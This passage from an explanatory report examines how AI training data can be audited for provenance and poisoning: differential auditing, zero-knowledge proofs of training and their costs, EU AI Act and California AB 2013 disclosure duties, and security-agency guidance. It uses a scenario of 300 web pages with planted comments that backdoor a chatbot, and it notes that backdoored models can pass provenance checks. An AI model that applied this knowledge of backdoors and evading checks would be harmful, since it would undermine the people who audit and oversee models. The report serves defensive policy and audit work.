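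If a developer provides no records, an auditor can only look for statistical signs that particular data was used. *Data Provenance via Differential Auditing* (Mu, Pang and Zhu, 2022) describes a way to do this by altering examples slightly and measuring how much the model's output changes. The change tends to be larger for examples the model has trained on. The test applies to whole groups of examples, such as one person's photographs, and provides evidence of use rather than proof.

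### Proofs that keep the data secret

Choi and colleagues' auditor sees the training data, the weights and the code, which few companies would willingly show anyone. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this disclosure. It lets a checker verify that a calculation was done correctly on hidden inputs, without revealing anything else about them. In principle, a developer could prove that a secret corpus with a published root produced a secret model.

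The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how one such system, ZKAudit, would work. The developer commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the committed data. If the commitment included web addresses, an auditor could count the pages from the Pravda network without seeing any of them.

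The difficulty is cost, because the proof has to cover every calculation in every training step. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compare ZKAudit and a similar system, Kaizen, with their own, which covers a test of the finished model and leaves out training. The table adds the fine-tuning scheme from Akgül and colleagues:

| System | What one proof covers | Model | Time to produce the proof |
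|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | One training step | Image model, 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds |
| Kaizen | One training step | Image model, 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | One fine-tuning step | Language model with small added weights (LoRA) | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | One test on 512 tokens | Language models, up to 13 billion parameters | Up to 131 seconds |

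The GPT-2 run in Choi and colleagues' test had 18,000 steps. At Kaizen's speed, proving them one after another would take

18,000 × 882 seconds ≈ 184 days,

even if a step cost no more for GPT-2, which has 12 times as many parameters as Kaizen's model. Leading language models are far larger still.

Akgül and colleagues limit their proofs to LoRA fine-tuning, which reduces the computation required. They put each example into a Merkle tree together with its source, its licence and a hash of the preprocessing code. For each step, the developer proves that the examples came from this tree and that the weights changed according to the declared method. The separate proofs combine into one of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in roughly 0.2 seconds. The proofs need rounded arithmetic, which raised the models' perplexity by 2% to 3%.

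The scheme can also enforce limits, such as capping medical examples at 5% of each pass through the data, but this depends on correct labels. It starts from a public base model and doesn't prove how that model was trained, so a fine-tuned model could inherit a backdoor from pre-training and still have a valid proof.

The proving speed that Akgül and colleagues report needs independent confirmation. Liang and colleagues took 41 to 59 seconds to prove the main operations in a single test of models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 512 tokens of input. A training step needs more calculation than a test, yet Akgül and colleagues report much shorter times for steps with 2,048-token sequences and a default batch of 64 examples. They used two to four graphics processors, while Liang and colleagues used one, but this explains little of the difference. Their model may have been much smaller,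 or their proof may cover less of the calculation.

In the test by Liang and colleagues, the developer instead commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. Because the weights are fixed first, the developer can't tune the model to the auditor's text. The 131 seconds for the largest model is a sum of estimates for separate operations, based on measurements with artificial inputs, not the time for one complete proof. Liang and colleagues also warn that a certificate doesn't guarantee the model's provenance. A backdoored model would get a valid certificate, and its score would look normal unless the auditor's text contained the trigger.

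### Cost, privacy and anonymous authors

The computation required is a good objection to zero-knowledge proofs of pre-training, but hashing the data requires much less. At about four bytes per token, Olmo 3's final mix is about 24 terabytes. One processor core can hash roughly a gigabyte per second, so it could hash the whole mix in about seven hours. Hashes of the 9.7 billion documents left after duplicate removal would take up about 310 gigabytes.

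Privacy depends on what the developer publishes. The root of a large corpus reveals practically nothing about any single document. A list of all the fingerprints is riskier, because someone who suspects the corpus contains a certain short text, such as a name and a diagnosis, can hash that text and look for a match in the list. Adding a secret random value to each document before hashing prevents this. For proofs of training, Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on isolated computers that both sides trust, so that the developer would share only hashes outside those computers.

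Legal exposure is harder to remove, because a proof that the corpus contains a certain book would help the book's publisher in court as much as it would help an auditor.

Signatures could also disadvantage people who don't use them. If developers favoured signed pages, they would favour organisations with staff to manage keys over the history society, or over a dissident who can't safely be named. An author can sign under a pseudonym and use the same key for years, but anyone can create thousands of keys, so a new pseudonymous key is little reason to trust a page. Developers could avoid excluding anyone by treating signatures as extra information and still accepting unsigned pages, but this wouldn't keep out unsigned poison.

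The most serious objection is that these records could give false assurance. A corpus full of planted comments could have a signed root, attested filters and a valid proof of training, and a customer might well take these to mean that the model is safe. The records would still help an investigator rule out tampering that occurred after the crawl.

### Use in practice by 2026

The simplest tools, such as the image hashes, are the most widely used. Hugging Face generates Croissant descriptions for many of the datasets it hosts, using whatever the uploaders entered. In 2025, NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue.

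Content credentials are mostly for new images. Leica sold a camera with them in 2023, OpenAI began attaching them to generated images in 2024, and Google built them into its Pixel 10 phone in 2025. They can do little for a corpus like Olmo 3's, which is text from crawls that end in 2024.

Proofs of training are still research prototypes. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, zero-knowledge work on training is only beginning to produce formal definitions and early systems, and proving which data produced a model is a longer-term goal.

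## What do laws and official guidance require?

As of December 2026, both the European Union and California require developers of large AI models to publish some information about their training data. These rules don't require developers to check the data for poisoning. The EU has written a rule that does for certain uses of AI, but it doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Security agencies offer more specific advice, but it isn't binding.

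Suppose a developer sells a chatbot in both places, and its corpus contains 300 web pages, each on a different small website, with planted comments that create a backdoor. The developer doesn't know about these pages. A rule could help if complying with it revealed the pages, or left records that let somebody trace them after a researcher reported the attack.

| Rule | Who it covers | Status in December 2026 |
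|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d): public summary of training content | Providers of general-purpose models | Binding, and enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(a): technical documentation for authorities | The same, except most open-source models | Binding, and enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15(5): data governance and resistance to poisoning | Providers of high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
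| California's AB 2013: public documentation of training data | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Binding since January 2026, but under challenge in court |
| Joint guidance on AI data security, and NIST's taxonomy of attacks | Anyone who wants to use them | Advice |

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Most large language models are general-purpose models. A high-risk system is either a product for a use that the AI Act treats as sensitive, such as screening job applicants, or a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device.

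### The EU's public summary

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, developers, including open-source developers, must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" that follows an official template. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the template and instructions, which cover data from every stage of training but not text that a finished model retrieves from the web.

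The template has three parts. In the first, the developer identifies the model and describes its data in general terms. It gives the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. In the second part, on sources, the developer names each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of its public data of one type, such as text, and describes the others. It must also list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content its own crawlers took from them. Smaller companies must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The third part covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

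If the developer's own crawler collected the 300 pages, the small websites would probably not appear on the list. A comment on a large site would also be hard to find, because the list would show only the site's name. If the pages came from Common Crawl, the developer would not have to list any domains, since the template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset compiled by someone else. A developer could therefore account for all the web pages in a corpus like Olmo 3's by naming Common Crawl and describing in general terms how it selected pages.

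The summary would be more useful against mass publication. The Pravda network's German site, for example, is so large that it would probably be in the top 10% if a developer had crawled it directly.

The template has no field for file hashes or for checks against poisoning. A planted trigger phrase is not normally illegal content, so the third part doesn't cover it either. These gaps reflect the summary's main purpose, which is to help people enforce their rights. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission explains how the summary will help rightsholders judge whether a developer mined their material lawfully. The explanatory notice also mentions researchers who want to study the risks of a model's data, but the template gives them little information about individual pages.

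The summary could help more with tracing faults. If a researcher reports that a public dataset contains the 300 pages, customers can check whether the developer named that dataset. The template also requires the developer to name any general-purpose model it modified and any model on the market that generated synthetic data for it. Customers could use these entries to trace a suspected fault from one model to the next. They still could not tell whether the pages had passed the developer's filters.

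Many of the summaries in that chain will be missing or incomplete. A company that modifies someone else's model has to publish a summary only if the change is large enough to make it the provider of a new model. The Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the computing power used for the original, and most fine-tuned models on Hugging Face are far below that. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to publish a summary. They may leave gaps if the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover, but they have to state and justify each one.

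### What the authorities can check

Developers must also prepare technical documentation, which the authorities can request and must keep confidential. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents, including the type and provenance of the data, how the developer cleaned and filtered it, and any measures to detect unsuitable sources. These details are closer to what an investigator of poisoning would need. But the Act doesn't require provenance for each document, and the developer in the example could describe its filters accurately without knowing that they had missed the 300 pages. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation requirement unless the Act classifies their model as posing systemic risk, a category for the most advanced models.

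Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk, among other duties, to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This should make it harder for an intruder to edit a stored corpus, but it would do little about malicious comments that a crawler collected from public pages.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models and restrict access to them. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template for the public summary correctly, but the Commission has ruled out checking individual works. The office would therefore have no reason to look for the 300 pages. It also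 has few staff. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

Enforcement has so far focused on getting developers to publish any summary of their training data. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), they score these on 242 measures of transparency and usefulness. The measures assess the summary, not the data, so a clear and complete summary could score well even if the data was heavily poisoned.

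The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. According to Mondaq, one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Another set dealt with safety and security. If the answers are insufficient, the office can then evaluate a model itself. In October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the Commission had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents but had not found an infringement or imposed a sanction.

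### The postponed duties on high-risk systems

The AI Act names data poisoning in Article 15(5), but only for high-risk systems. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed this article and Article 10. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. They were delayed partly because the technical standards meant to give companies practical ways to comply were late. Some press coverage has not mentioned the postponement. Segre's *Envenenar la IA* (November 2026), for example, presented both articles as existing obligations.

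*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Article 10 requires providers to have suitable practices for managing their data. These must cover, among other things, how they collected the data, where it came from and how they cleaned it. The data must be relevant to the system's purpose, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

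Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring correct data. A company that trains a model on a few thousand job applications could check them by hand. Nobody could do that for a pre-training corpus, and "to the best extent possible" presumably doesn't require it. A company that builds a recruitment tool on the developer's chatbot model would not normally have the corpus, and the article doesn't make clear how far the company would have to look into the data behind the model.

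Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act may help, since it requires a supplier and the maker of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information the maker needs. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, but a supplier can still pass on only the information it has recorded.

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how they behave. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and attacks on pre-trained components. This covers a backdoored base model. "Unauthorised" doesn't clearly describe someone who posts a comment through a site's own form, but the explicit reference to manipulated training data makes it hard to argue that planted comments fall outside the rule.

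The article requires measures but does not guarantee that they will work. A provider could run filters and a backdoor scanner in good faith and still miss the 300 pages. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that machine-learning research on robustness covers unwanted changes in a model's output whether or not an adversary caused them. The Act instead covers attacks in Article 15(5) and errors and faults in a more general paragraph. A provider that finds a wrong date in its data may not know which paragraph applies.

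Tracing would also remain difficult. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation, but not the training data itself, for 10 years after a system goes on the market. The automatic logs that the Act requires record what a finished system does, so they would not show when a page entered training. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

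Under a change made by the Digital Omnibus, the Act has since 2 December 2026 banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban includes general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards against such output. The regulation gives data cleaning as one possible safeguard. This is a reason to check training data for the kind of images found in LAION-5B, but not for poisoned data in general.

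### AB 2013 and the xAI case

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It mainly requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites, covering at least twelve topics, according to a court opinion quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). These topics include the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. Developers must also describe any cleaning or modification and give the dates they first used the datasets. The law sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair business practices to enforce it.

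A developer could comply with a summary that describes a large collection of public web text without mentioning the 300 pages in it. The date of first use might help a little with tracing, because an investigator could rule out earlier models and checkpoints. But the law doesn't require a log of individual pages, and a date for a dataset of billions of pages helps little if the developer trained on all of it from the start.

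Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law days before it took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's complaint about a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argues that its datasets are valuable because competitors don't know what is in them, so forced disclosure takes its property without compensation. It also argues that the law is too vague and compels speech in violation of the First Amendment.

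These objections partly conflict. If a developer can satisfy the law with a few general sentences, it need not reveal much of value. But a developer can't be sure in advance that the state will accept general sentences, so the vagueness could lead a cautious company to reveal more than the law requires.

CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI treats personal data and copyrighted works it obtained from other people as its own trade secrets. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply. The Knight Institute, which also supports the law, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems, and that disclosure would let users make informed choices.

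On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continues. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* explains that he found xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed. *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the company's May brief called the decision "flawed from top to bottom". CAIDP expected the appeals court to issue an opinion before the end of the year. Lawfare notes that the outcome may depend on how strictly the court applies the First Amendment, which could also affect other AI transparency laws.

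The EU tried to address the trade-secret objection in its template. Developers don't have to reveal the proportions of their data mix. For data licensed from rightsholders, they need only confirm that they have licences and state the type of data. This protects trade secrets but leaves out detail that could help an outsider trace a fault.

Trade secrecy is a much weaker objection when developers only have to keep records and show them to a regulator that must keep them confidential. But neither the EU nor California requires developers to record the address, hash and date of use of each page in a general-purpose model's corpus.

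### Advice from security agencies

The most specific official advice on the integrity of AI training data is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published in May 2025. It recommends that organisations choose reliable sources and track the provenance of data in a signed record that can be added to but not altered. It also recommends hashes to detect altered files and digital signatures to authenticate revisions.

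For web-scale datasets, the agencies warn about lapsed domains and malicious edits made just before a snapshot, the two attacks that Carlini and colleagues studied. They recommend that dataset makers publish hashes and that users check them. Checking hashes would catch a swapped image but not the 300 pages, because the comments were already there when the crawler arrived.

The provenance record would be much more useful. With the addresses from the researcher's report, the developer could find all the pages, see which datasets contained them, and learn when training first used them, if the record covered that. The developer could then choose a clean checkpoint, or at least know that it had none. The agencies' advice would help more with tracing than any law now in force, but only for developers who choose to follow it.

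NIST's 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is also voluntary. It distinguishes poisoning that damages a model generally, poisoning aimed at a few chosen inputs, backdoors, and direct changes to a model's weights, and it discusses the limits of known defences. It gives developers a list of attacks to test for, but no reliable way to find poisoned pages. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of voluntary guidance that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI.

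Contracts and standards can give advice some force. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, so a standard that included provenance records would give developers a strong reason to keep them. The agencies also suggest that customers demand a formal certificate that a supplier's data contains no *known* compromised material, but the developer in the example could honestly sign one because it doesn't know about the 300 pages.
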